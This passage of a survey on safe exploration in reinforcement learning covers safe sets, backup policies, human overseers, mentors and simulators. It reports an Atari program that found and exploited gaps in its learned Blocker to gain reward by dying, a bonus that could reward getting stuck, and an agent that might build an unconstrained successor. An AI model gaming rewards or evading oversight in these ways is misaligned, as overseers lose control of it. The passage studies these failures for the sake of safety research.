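The researchers tested the method on a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, with a hill the rover could not climb and a crater it could not leave. The rover could manage slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25. Each version ran for 525 rounds or until its first unsafe move.

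| Version | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| Without expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |
| Without a required way back | Soon got stuck with no safe route onwards |
| Without a safety limit | Crossed the crater's edge and tried an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Tried an unsafe move after some exploration |

The rover needed both the safety limit and a way back, and it needed expanders to make progress. But the researchers set β to 2, a choice meant to keep the rover safe in each round rather than over the whole run. They also had to tune the kernel to get both safety and good exploration, which would be harder on unmapped terrain.

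### Acting only while rescue is possible

Many machines keep moving while the program decides, so a state can look safe when it is already too late to prevent damage. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with a simulated gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but too much makes the combustion chamber hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. At each step the program can change the fuel level f by 0.05 or leave it alone, and the humming h becomes

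h′ = max(2f′h, f′/5)

Strong humming keeps growing while the fuel level is above 0.5. The reward rises with fuel and falls with humming, and a reward below −1 counts as damage.

At a fuel level of 0.95 and a humming of 4, the reward is 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.6. But even if the program cuts the fuel at every step, the humming rises to 7.2 and then 12.2, and the reward drops to −2.9. No other sequence of actions avoids the damage either, so Hans and colleagues call this state *supercritical*. If the program instead cuts the fuel from a level of 0.6 and a humming of 1, the humming goes to 1.1, 1.1 and 0.99, and keeps falling after that.

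To stay out of supercritical states, the program needs a backup policy that can bring the system back to safety, and a *safety function* that checks each action in advance. The safety function estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the program took the action once and then switched to the backup policy. The program may take the action only if this estimate is above the threshold, whereas PI-SRL makes no such check.

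The backup policy can be the plant's old controller. In one experiment it was a simple rule that raised the fuel level at 0.4 or below and otherwise lowered it. In another, the program learned a backup policy from 324 recorded steps by a teacher, using a version of Q-learning's equation that maximises the worst reward to come instead of the total:

Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min[R(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

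In both experiments, the program explored most of the safe area without damage. The learned backup policy was worse at avoiding low rewards, so the safety function ruled out actions sooner and the program explored less. One of the two learning methods the researchers tried still found the optimal policy from either set of data, so the area the program missed evidently didn't matter for the task.

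The weak point is the safety function, which has to rate untried actions using data from runs without accidents. Hans and colleagues leave open how to estimate its error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022), robots instead treat states as safe if they have already completed the task from them, and explore beyond those states only while they can probably return. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues, 2024), a robot arm first learns to dodge obstacles from any starting position. While it learns other tasks, this dodging policy is used to estimate the risk of a collision and to supply a different action when the risk is too high. *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues, 2018) proposes an approach that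 needs no safety function covering the whole environment.

### SOOPER

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, January 2026) applied recoverability to a limit on expected total cost. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a conservative *prior policy*, trained in a simulator or on old data, and uses it as the backup. SOOPER also trains several neural networks to predict the next state and measures uncertainty by their disagreement, σ.

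On the real system, the program checks each action before taking it. It goes ahead only if

C + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d

where C is the cost so far, d is the budget for the attempt, and γᵗ discounts later costs. Q is a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the program takes the action and then follows the prior policy. It includes a penalty of λσ for the uncertainty at each step. Suppose the budget is 10 and the program has used 6. If the model predicts a further cost of 2 with an uncertainty penalty of 1, the total is 9 and the program takes the action. In a less familiar state the penalty might be 3, which brings the total to 11, so the prior policy acts instead. Unlike SaGui's guide, the prior policy takes over while it can still finish within the budget.

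Between attempts, the program improves its exploring policy in the learned model, where mistakes are harmless. A simulated attempt ends when the prior policy would take over, and the final reward is a low estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there. If that estimate is 5 and a safe route earns 8, the program learns to take the route. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, measured harm increased on two tasks. The program also gets a bonus for visiting states the model is uncertain about. The data it collects there reduce the penalty in later checks, so the program can try more actions.

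The safety theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every attempt. It assumes that:

- random disturbances follow a bell curve
- the system, the reward and the cost change no faster than known rates
- the system satisfies a smoothness bound like SafeOpt's, with B known
- the prior policy is safe in every model that the initial knowledge allows
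- the model's uncertainty intervals really do contain the truth

A second theorem limits the total reward lost over N attempts, compared with the best safe policy. If the system is simple enough to learn, this loss grows roughly as √N. With 100 times as many attempts, the total loss is about 10 times larger, so the average loss per attempt falls to a tenth. Earlier theorems often covered only the final policy and allowed any amount of poor performance before it.

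As with SafeOpt, the proof requires great caution. For a system with seven state variables, a discount factor of 0.99, a confidence factor of 2, noise of 0.1 and a largest cost of 1, its formula sets λ at about 7,200. An uncertainty of 0.0014 in a single step would then use up a budget of 10, and the prior policy would choose nearly all the actions. Wendl and colleagues tried various values of λ on one task and found that larger ones kept costs within the limit more reliably, without much loss of reward.

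The experiments compared SOOPER with SAILR, an earlier method with a backup policy, and with CRPO and Primal-Dual, two standard methods that don't guarantee safety during learning. All four started from the same prior policy. On five simulated tasks whose physics differed from what the prior policy had trained on, SOOPER stayed within the safety limit throughout learning. Its returns were similar to or higher than those of every competitor that also met the limit. The prior policy also helped with learning. On a navigation task with a smaller goal, programs that started from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 attempts. A program that started from the prior policy but used a simple braking rule as its backup stayed safe and learned more slowly than SOOPER.

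The hardware test used a fast remote-controlled car that took 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator. In five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward while meeting the limit throughout. It also improved on a prior policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving. The car could touch the tyres and still meet the limit, because contact was counted by the car's kinetic energy and gentle bumps added little.

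### Safety in every sampled model

SOOPER reduces everything the program doesn't know to a single penalty. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from May 2026 that shares four researchers with SOOPER's, instead keep several complete models of the system and require the policy to be safe in all of them. Before each attempt, the program looks for the policy that earns the most in the average model, subject to

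expected cost in model m ≤ d − Δ, for every m = 1, …, M
expected total uncertainty along the route ≥ d_σ

where Δ is a safety margin and d_σ the least uncertainty the policy must encounter, so that the attempt provides new data.

Suppose the budget is 10 and three models predict that a policy will have costs of 4, 6 and 12. A program that used only the average, 7.3, would accept the policy. This program rejects it because one model predicts a cost above the budget. As data come in, the program adjusts each model to fit them, and it may later accept the same policy if the prediction of 12 was wrong.

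The requirement on uncertainty replaces SOOPER's bonus. This requirement has no effect when the highest-reward policy already provides enough information. When no safe policy can meet it, uncertainty about the safe policies is already low, so the program stops exploring and picks the best one.

The proof requires drawing enough random models that at least one is within a small distance ζ of the real system everywhere. The margin Δ covers the remaining difference. The safety theorem assumes disturbances that follow a bell curve, a known kernel and B, and at least one policy that is safe, with room to spare, in every model the initial knowledge allows. The limit then holds in every attempt with probability at least 1 − 2δ. With two further technical assumptions about the kernel, the program finishes after a finite number of attempts with a policy within ε of the best one it could safely reach.

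The number of models required is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

where n is the number of state variables and exp(−φ) the chance that a random function from the Gaussian process stays within ζ of its mean everywhere. With n = 4, B = 2, φ = 3 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1.5 billion models. Even this is optimistic. In an attempt of 100 steps, with a largest cost of 1 per step and noise of 0.1, keeping the margin Δ down to 1 requires a ζ of 0.000005, which would make φ far larger than 3. Vignola and colleagues describe the bound as a worst case. They used 30 models in their experiments with Gaussian processes and five in those with neural networks.

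Thirty models were enough on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. The program stayed within the limit and achieved nearly the best possible return, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit on both tasks. The main experiments drew the models with a fast method that the theorem doesn't cover. In a separate comparison of three ways to draw them, two never exceeded the limit and one exceeded it slightly on the cart task.

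The researchers also say that the version with neural networks is a heuristic to which the theorems don't apply. They compared it with SOOPER and with MBPO, a similar method without the extra caution, running it 25 times on each of five simulated tasks. It stayed within the limit throughout and earned more reward than the competitors that also did. MBPO exceeded the limit on some tasks. On the same kind of race car, they trained it first on 25,000 recorded steps and then let it learn over 75 attempts, in three separate runs. It earned more reward than its prior policy and stayed within the limit, whereas the version that used only the average had higher costs. They didn't test SOOPER on the car. The limit again allowed light contact with the tyres, and the published costs are averages over the three runs, so a hard collision in one of them might not be visible.

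### Objections and replies

In the example with the safety score, safety depends on the engineers' claim that the score changes by at most 2 per unit. If the true figure is 4, the score at x = 0.5 could be −1, and they would test that setting believing it was safe. Safe data can show that such a figure is too low, but can't confirm that it is high enough, because the steepest drop may lie just outside the safe set. The quadrotor researchers dropped L, but this only moved the assumption into the kernel, which also determines how much neighbouring settings can differ. A better answer is to add a margin to physical limits that engineers often know, such as how fast a motor can accelerate. If they assume 4 when the truth is 2, the first step shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25, so they need more tests but stay safe.

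Safe regions can also be separated by unsafe ones. Suppose settings up to x = 1 are safe, those between 1 and 1.5 are not, and the best setting is at 2. A program that starts at 0 will approach 1 and stop there, however much data it collects. The same can happen with policies. A car may be able to pass a tyre safely on the left or the right, but gradually changing one route into the other would at some point send the car into the tyre. SafeOpt, SafeMDP and Vignola and colleagues' method therefore guarantee only the best result reachable from the starting point. The simplest remedy is to add a starting point, since one safe demonstration in the other region lets the program explore there too. Vignola and colleagues add that a smaller safety margin can connect regions that a larger one separates. SOOPER's second theorem isn't limited to the region around the starting point, apparently because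 the program can begin a policy that it can't yet certify and switch to the prior policy when the check fails.

A wrong model is a more serious problem, because the program may assign low uncertainty to predictions that are wrong. Neural networks trained on the same data can all make the same error outside those data, and their disagreement will then be small. Researchers have so far addressed this problem mostly through experiments. Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to controls that range from −1 to 1. This violated their assumption about noise, and the prior policies had trained without such disturbances, but SOOPER still met the limit on all five tasks. The result is encouraging for moderate errors, but it is weak evidence about dangers that neither the simulator nor the data contain, such as an oil patch on the track. The prior policy itself might be unsafe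 there, and the program would have nothing safe to fall back on.

But too much caution can stop learning altogether. If the intervals are wide enough, the safe set never grows, and if the backup policy is weak, the safety function blocks most of what the program could learn from. Several methods now address this directly. A 2025 paper, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, starts with several backup policies and trains an additional one to enlarge the region from which the system can recover. SOOPER reached the best performance from three prior policies with different degrees of caution, so starting from a cautious policy need not limit the final result. When Vignola and colleagues set their exploration requirement too high, no safe policy could meet it and exploration ended early, but setting it very low made learning slow.

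Both 2026 methods also learn in separate attempts, and somebody has to put the car back at the start after each one. Neither works yet for a machine that has to learn in one continuous run.

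## People who intervene or answer requests for help

A safe set or a backup policy requires somebody to describe danger in advance, as a formula, a model or a controller. When nobody can do that, a person may still recognise danger on sight. That person can watch the learner and block dangerous actions, which depends on the person noticing the danger. Alternatively, the learner can work alone and decide when to ask for help, which depends on the learner detecting that a situation is unfamiliar.

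### Watching every action

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested the first arrangement on three Atari games. Nothing in these games is really catastrophic, so the researchers picked one outcome in each that the program must never cause:

- in Pong, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen
- in Space Invaders, shooting the player's own defensive barriers
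- in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level

For the first 4.5 hours of training, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game frame by frame. Whenever the program proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher substituted a safe one and the program received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to predict from the screen and the proposed action whether the researcher would have intervened. They set its threshold so that it would miss as few catastrophic actions as possible, even if it blocked some safe ones. The Blocker replaced the researcher for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, when the game ran at normal speed.

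Without oversight, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell 50-fold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but did not reach zero.

Road Runner has more varied ways to die, and a player who dies at the right moment benefits by repeating part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the program found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker had probably seen few frames like that. In effect, the program's random exploration searched for the Blocker's mistakes, and the reward reinforced each one it found. Saunders and colleagues then checked the 20,000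 training frames, found some wrong labels, and spent twenty minutes correcting them, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

The Blocker also had to stay on permanently. In comparison runs, a person blocked catastrophes at first, and afterwards the program only received a large penalty for each one, but it never stopped causing them. Tests in Pong suggest that the program was forgetting how to avoid them. A program that had mastered the game still attempted a catastrophic action about once in 80 games, and this rate fell to zero only when the researchers switched off learning and made the program always take its top-rated action. During training, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 30%. Once a program stops encountering a danger, it gets no more data about it, and further training can overwrite what it had learned.

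The labour required is

C = t · ρ · N

where t is the time a person needs per frame, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of frames the person must watch to see one such example. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 examples and 166 frames, which gives about 4.4 hours. But once the program had learned to avoid the danger, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from a program that was already this careful would take 110 days without a break, so a safer learner makes it more expensive to train the Blocker.

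Harder games would take even more human time. In Montezuma's Revenge, where walking off a ledge could count as a catastrophe, a program might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms that have ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimate that this would take a year or more of human time. Evans estimates three years in *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a set of slides about the same work. They propose having the program seek out catastrophes early, for instance in simulation, so that ρ is low while the person is watching. They also suggest calling the person only when the program approaches something new, but then the program must never overlook a new danger.

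### Stopping where an expert would not go

A person can also press a stop button. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, studied a stop that ends the attempt, with no further reward, whenever the learner leaves a set of permitted states. A supervisor can trigger the stop by hand. The program can also build the set from recordings of an expert. It needs only the states, not the actions, so video may be enough.

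Removing states could remove the best policy along with them. The researchers proved that the loss is limited:

J(π_e) − J(π̂) ≤ H · Σ h(s)

Here J(π_e) is the expert's expected return, J(π̂) is the expected return of the best policy under the stop rule, and H is the number of steps in an attempt, each worth a reward of at most 1. The sum runs over the removed states, and h(s) is the chance that the expert visits state s at least once in an attempt. If an attempt has 100 steps and the designers remove 50 states that the expert visits once in 10,000 attempts each, the loss is at most 0.5 out of a possible 100. If they remove only states the expert never visits, the best policy under the stop rule does at least as well as the expert, and the learner may find a better policy than the expert's inside the set.

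On a frozen lake with holes, removing half the states made learning much faster and barely lowered final performance. About ten expert runs were enough to choose which states to remove. The theorem is little help in deciding how many runs to record, because for a task with 16 states it would require about 7.4 million to estimate the total visiting probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. Recordings of poor experts worked nearly as well as those of good ones.

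Ainsworth and colleagues mainly wanted to speed up learning, and they didn't measure harm. Their method stops the learner only after it has entered a forbidden state, which is fine when a slow robot enters the wrong room but too late when a robot has hit somebody. Stopping can also be dangerous. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of stopping powers in engineering and law, points out that even an escalator's emergency stop can injure riders, and that a process plant has to shut down in sequence. A helicopter can't stop safely in mid-air, so it needs a pilot or a backup policy that can keep flying.

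### Correcting robots by hand

Robotics researchers now use human intervention mostly to speed up learning. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025), an operator watches a robot arm practise and can take over at any moment with a 3D mouse. The robot starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and learns from both its own attempts and the operator's corrections. The table compares this method with an imitation method that received a similar number of attempts and corrections but only copied the human actions. Each success rate comes from 100 trials.

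| Task | Training time | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

The corrections were essential for some tasks. When trained by the same method with 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the robot inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never assembled the dashboard. As the robot improved, the operator intervened less and eventually not at all. The researchers considered live correction unsuitable for whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, so they relied on recorded demonstrations for those tasks.

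This is strong evidence about learning speed but weaker evidence about safety. Luo and colleagues don't count accidents or near misses, and they say that operators stepped in when the robot was merely stuck as well as when it was heading for a state it couldn't recover from. The robot assembled a computer that booted afterwards, so training hadn't ruined the delicate parts. This was probably due largely to the low-level controller, which the researchers designed to be safe even when the learner chose random actions.

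*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) is designed to get more out of each correction by giving the robot a bonus for every step in which a person is in control. The bonus draws the robot towards what the person did, without treating the person's actions as correct. Added carelessly, it would teach the robot to get into trouble. Suppose finishing the task earns 1, the bonus is 0.5 per step, and a rescue takes ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, being rescued is worth about 4.8, so the robot would do better by getting stuck than by succeeding. *Q-OIL* therefore keeps two value estimates, one with the bonus and one without. The robot uses the first to choose actions, but the value of later states always comes from the second, so the bonus can't spread back to the mistakes that led to the rescue. In simulation, a version with a single estimate performed worse as the bonus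 grew.

On three tasks with a real robot arm, *Q-OIL* reached success rates 10 to 50% higher than competing methods, with almost 30% less human effort. It also improved a large pretrained model that controls two arms. After training, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 trials, while the best competing method never succeeded. In a coffee-pouring task, the success rates were 70% and 30%, based on only ten trials.

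Other projects reduce the human share of the work. *UniIntervene* (2026) uses an automated agent to do some of the intervening. On five real tasks, it raised the average success rate by 8.6% and cut human interventions by 57% compared with Luo and colleagues' method. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), adjusts the timing of the automated help as the robot improves and keeps a human override as a separate safety layer. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a robot model that learns from batches of its own attempts and from human corrections, on tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry. Learning this way roughly halved its failures. Demonstrations also take time. For *Res-HIL* (2026), recording 100 of them took about half an hour for putting a peg in a hole and an hour for handling a cable.

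### When the learner decides to ask

All these projects need somebody to keep watching. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) instead studies a learner that works alone and calls a *mentor* when it needs one. The learner can't tell whether an untried action leads to a shortcut or a cliff, but a mentor who knows can show it what to do.

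The mentor may be far from optimal. *Regret* here is the difference between the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point and the total the learner actually earned:

regret = E[Σ r(mentor's states and actions)] − E[Σ r(learner's states and actions)]

The agent's sum and the mentor's sum each follow their own sequence of states, which makes regret a suitable measure for irreversible mistakes. An agent that wrecks its helicopter can still count as asymptotically optimal, but its regret keeps growing because the mentor would still be flying.

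To avoid asking about every state, the learner has to transfer advice between similar ones. The researchers assume that

‖P(s, m(s)) − P(s, m(s′))‖ ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

where m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, P gives the probabilities of the next state, and L limits how fast the difference can grow with distance, much like the Lipschitz constant in SafeOpt. A doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, for example, should be nearly as good for a spot of 3.1 mm.

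At each step, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The program predicts what the mentor would do.
2. It looks for a nearby state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If it finds one within a distance ε, it takes the action. If not, it asks, and does what the mentor does.

It also asks at random now and then, to improve its predictions.

The learner's average regret per step and the share of steps on which it asks for help must both shrink towards zero as the number of steps T grows. Achieving only one is trivial, because the learner could avoid all regret by always asking, or avoid all requests by never asking. Plaut and colleagues prove that their algorithm achieves both, even with infinitely many states and no resets.

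For this to work, the learner's extra risk of an irreparable mistake, compared with the mentor's, must shrink as runs get longer, even when added up over the whole run rather than measured per step. Over a million steps, an extra 1% chance of a disaster at the start would reduce reward by up to 10,000 steps' worth on average, and in a run 100 times as long the loss would be 100 times as large. The algorithm therefore uses a smaller ε for longer runs. If a single number describes the state, ε is 0.001 for a million steps and 0.0001 for 100 million.

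The difficulty is how slowly the questions become rarer. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bounds on both regret and questions grow as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. With n = 1 and a million steps, the learner asks on about 3% of them. With n = 10 it asks on about 53%, and the share would fall to 1% only after 10⁴⁴ steps. A helicopter simulator with 21 state variables would be worse still. The researchers suggest starting from existing data, so that the mentor doesn't have to cover the whole space one question at a time. The algorithm also needs to measure similarity perfectly, and they acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is a major open problem.

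### An agent that expects a possible disaster

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the distance measure with a general aversion to anything new. Its agent is a variant of AIXI, the theoretical agent that considers every computable world. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers worlds in which the reward can drop to −L, a very large loss. After a long run of good rewards, the agent avoids new schemes because they could improve its rewards only slightly and might lead to that loss.

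The agent normally takes whatever action it expects to be best. A safe mentor takes over whenever the best expected value, averaged over future rewards, falls to −1 or below. If p is the probability that the agent gives to permanent disaster and everything else would earn the maximum of 1, this happens when

(1 − p) · 1 − p · L ≤ −1, or p ≥ 2/(L + 1)

With L = 1,000, a 0.2% suspicion of disaster is enough. At random times that become rarer, one of the agent's mentors takes over for a while, and the agent learns from the results. The agent never explores on its own initiative. It resembles the mentor-guided agent that Cohen, Catt and Hutter had proposed to get around their theorem about agents that try everything.

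According to the capability theorem, the agent eventually does about as well as the best of its mentors, or better, at almost every step. The number of exceptions up to step T grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), so their share shrinks towards zero. The mentors' share of the work also shrinks, but slowly. With the theorem's schedule and a discount factor of 0.99, around step one million a mentor has a 1% chance of taking over at each step when no mentor is in control, and keeps control for about 230 steps, so the mentors still do about 70% of the work. Around step one trillion, they do about 4%. Takeovers for safety are additional, but their expected number has a fixed limit, however long the agent runs.

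According to the safety theorem, if L is large enough, the agent's own optimising policy is never the first to cause a simple kind of event, meaning one that a short computer program can recognise. Suppose nobody has ever opened a certain valve. The agent's data fit an ordinary world and a world in which opening the valve brings a reward of −L forever equally well. Because a short program can describe the second world, the agent gives it a noticeable probability, and the prospect of −L outweighs any likely gain. The agent's policy therefore won't open the valve unless a mentor has opened it first.

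The required loss is

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and C is an unknown constant. Each extra bit doubles L. Ruling out an event that takes 100 bits to describe would need an L of at least about 10³⁰, if C isn't negative. The limit on safety takeovers grows in proportion to L, so with a loss that large the theorem no longer promises that they will be rare in practice. "Harm to a person" probably takes far more than 100 bits to define. A broader, simpler event that includes the harm would also do, but then the agent avoids harmless things as well. Ebtekar and Cohen note that their agent can't produce a new outcome that requires more skill than its mentors have. They also admit that nobody can compute the agent exactly, and that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor may be powerless to stop.

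### What the person has to get right

A supervisor can block only the dangers they notice in time. Saunders and colleagues made this easy by choosing catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. Evans gives a harder example, a truck speeding on a slippery road, where the fatal decision comes well before anything looks wrong. He recommends blocking early, which leaves a margin for human error but gives the learner less experience near the limit of what is safe.

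People who supervise a robot may intervene too late to prevent harm. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people supervising simulated robots in 24 training runs. The robot's latest action was about equally good whether or not the person stepped in. Progress over the preceding steps was a better predictor, with people taking over when the robot had stalled or was losing ground. That works when a robot is struggling with a peg, because the delay does no harm. But someone who reacts to stalled progress could easily miss a single fatal action during a run that is otherwise going well. The study didn't test this, since its tasks involved no dangerous actions, and eight people is a small sample.

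Supervisors find it harder to stay attentive as the learner improves. Evans reports that Google's self-driving cars went 1,244 miles between interventions in 2015 and 5,128 in 2016. At the 30 miles per hour implied by his totals, a safety driver in 2016 would have watched for about 170 hours for each intervention. A falling intervention rate doesn't mean that supervision takes less time, so robots reported to need 57% fewer interventions may not need 57% less watching. A learner that asks for help frees the mentor between questions, but only if it recognises every situation in which it needs help. The mentor can also answer later if the task can pause, but a helicopter in a gust needs the answer immediately.

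The person's job is easier in one way when the agent asks for help. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their mentor only has to know a safe action, whereas the overseer in the Atari experiments had to recognise every catastrophic one. But the guarantees depend on how safely the mentor acts. In Plaut and colleagues' theorem, a learner that crashes exactly as often as its mentor has no regret. In Ebtekar and Cohen's, once mentors have caused an event often enough, the agent's own policy may cause it too.

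A mentor who is safe alone may also be unsafe when taking over from somebody else. A careful driver who never skids has little practice controlling a car that is already skidding. *ROVE* (2026), a study of human corrections to humanoid robots, treats the corrections as mixed in quality. It cites evidence that a mismatch between the person's posture and the robot's at the moment of takeover can make the robot jerk and perform worse afterwards. Mentors therefore need practice in the states that the learner gets into, and a safe place to get it.

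## Exploring in simulators and isolated test environments

A learner makes more mistakes than its mentor, so it has a greater need for a safe place to practise. In a simulator, a program learning to fly a helicopter can crash a million times and use up only computing time. But the simulator has to match reality in the situations that matter for the task, or the program will learn behaviour that fails in the real world. The program's actions in the simulator must also have no effects outside it. A simulated helicopter easily meets this second condition because it can't hit anybody. The condition is much harder to meet when the program's actions are computer commands, because the same command can run in a test or on somebody's real system.

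### Simulating what nobody has measured

Suppose engineers want to simulate a car that has to stop before it reaches a wall. With full braking, the car needs a distance of

v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, g the acceleration of gravity and μ the grip of the tyres on the road. At 10 metres per second, that is 6.4 metres on dry asphalt (μ = 0.8) and 51 metres on ice (μ = 0.1). Gentle braking tells the engineers almost nothing about μ, because the car slows down in the same way on any surface where the tyres hold. Only a skid reveals the limit. To build a simulator that lets the program skid safely, the engineers first need data from real skids.

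They can sometimes get those data where skidding is harmless, such as on an empty track. Or they can rely on equations that hold in both gentle and dangerous conditions, as the Stanford group did when it fitted a helicopter model mostly to ordinary flight data. If neither is possible, they can use *domain randomisation*, training the program in many copies of the simulator with different values of μ, much as quadrotor designers vary the simulated physics.

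Domain randomisation helps with performance, but a policy that meets a collision limit on average across the randomised copies can still be unsafe in the real environment. Suppose five copies have a μ of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and the designers accept an average of 0.2 collisions per attempt. A car that starts braking 13 metres from the wall hits it only in the first copy, so the policy meets the limit, but if the real road has a μ of 0.2, the car hits the wall every time.

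As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, put a bound on this error:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) · D

Here γ is the discount factor, L limits how fast future costs can change from one state to the next, and D is the average distance between the simulators' predictions and what would really happen. Nobody can calculate D without data from the real system. SPiDR therefore estimates it from how much the simulators disagree with each other, and adds a penalty to the safety cost of each step:

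c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ · v(s, a)

where v is the variance of the predicted next state across the simulators and λ sets the degree of caution. If the car brakes gently, all five copies predict the same speed a tenth of a second later, so the penalty is zero. If it brakes fully, they predict speeds between 9.0 and 9.8 metres per second, a variance of about 0.08. With λ = 5, that adds 0.4 to the cost of the step, so the policy learns to brake early and gently. SOOPER uses a similar penalty for learning on the real machine, whereas SPiDR does all its learning in simulation.

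The researchers tested the method on a fast remote-controlled car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, running five trials with each car policy and ten with each robot policy. On the robot, each step with a joint near the end of its range counted as unsafe, because the legs can collide and make the robot fall. Policies from ordinary domain randomisation met the limits in simulation but far exceeded them on both machines, while SPiDR's policies met them on both. With SPiDR, the robot completed every trial without falling. Policies from RAMU, an earlier method for coping with inaccurate simulators, followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, but RAMU had trained with a single setting of the simulator, which probably explains much of the difference.

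Caution didn't reduce performance much in these tests, and it helped on the car because the less cautious policies often overshot the target. Simpler remedies worked less well. In a simulated version of the car task, widening the range of throttle strengths from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 didn't make ordinary domain randomisation safe. On the real car, policies trained with a permitted cost of zero still broke the limit.

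SPiDR's safety theorem requires a large enough λ, but the engineers can't calculate how large that is. As and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ on the real machine and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit, so the first run is safe only if the starting value is high enough. The simulators, like SOOPER's neural networks, can also agree with one another and all be wrong, for example if they all leave out ice. Some evidence suggests that SPiDR can tolerate moderate errors of this kind. In one simulated test, policies were trained on a simple car model without tyre forces and then drove in a more realistic one. SPiDR was the only method tested that stayed within the cost limit.

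### Rating imagined behaviour

Even a perfect simulator of a car doesn't tell the program which outcomes are bad. ReQueST, a method from Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, lets a person judge imagined behaviour before the program acts:

1. The program trains a *generative model* on recorded behaviour. This neural network can produce plausible starting states and predict what follows each action.
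2. With this model, the program composes hypothetical behaviours that it expects to learn from.
3. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The program trains several networks to predict these labels, and together they form the *reward model*.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the person is satisfied with the reward model.
5. Only then does the program act. It uses the generative model to plan ahead and picks the actions with the highest predicted reward.

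In step 2, the program looks for the behaviour τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the probability of the behaviour according to the generative model, J measures how useful a label would be, and λ now sets how realistic the behaviour has to be. The program uses four versions of J in turn:

- The first favours behaviour that the networks disagree about, where a label is most likely to change their predictions.
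- The second favours behaviour with a high predicted reward, so that the person can catch anything the reward model wrongly considers good.
- The third favours behaviour with a low predicted reward, which adds examples of danger that ordinary behaviour would rarely produce.
- The fourth favours behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled so far.

In a driving video game, for example, the second version produced a car that followed the road around a bend, while the third produced one that left the road as quickly as possible.

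The main safety test was a small two-dimensional map with a goal in one corner and a trap in the opposite one. The program started near the goal in training and near the trap in the final test. Methods that collected labels only on real behaviour hardly ever visited the trap in training, so they never learned about it and failed in 75% of the final tests. ReQueST collected labels on imagined positions all over the map, including the trap. Its reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the program never entered the trap. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), a post about the work, shows the program reaching the goal in roughly 60 to 80% of tests. ReQueST also did much better than those methods in the driving game.

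These results come from favourable conditions. A program that always gave the correct label stood in for the person. The researchers designed the map so that real behaviour would miss the trap, and they got good results there only with λ = 0, which let the system request labels for any position, reachable or not. This works on a map because every pair of coordinates is a meaningful place. In the driving game, where unrealistic images can be hard to label, the best setting allowed only behaviour that was possible under the generative model.

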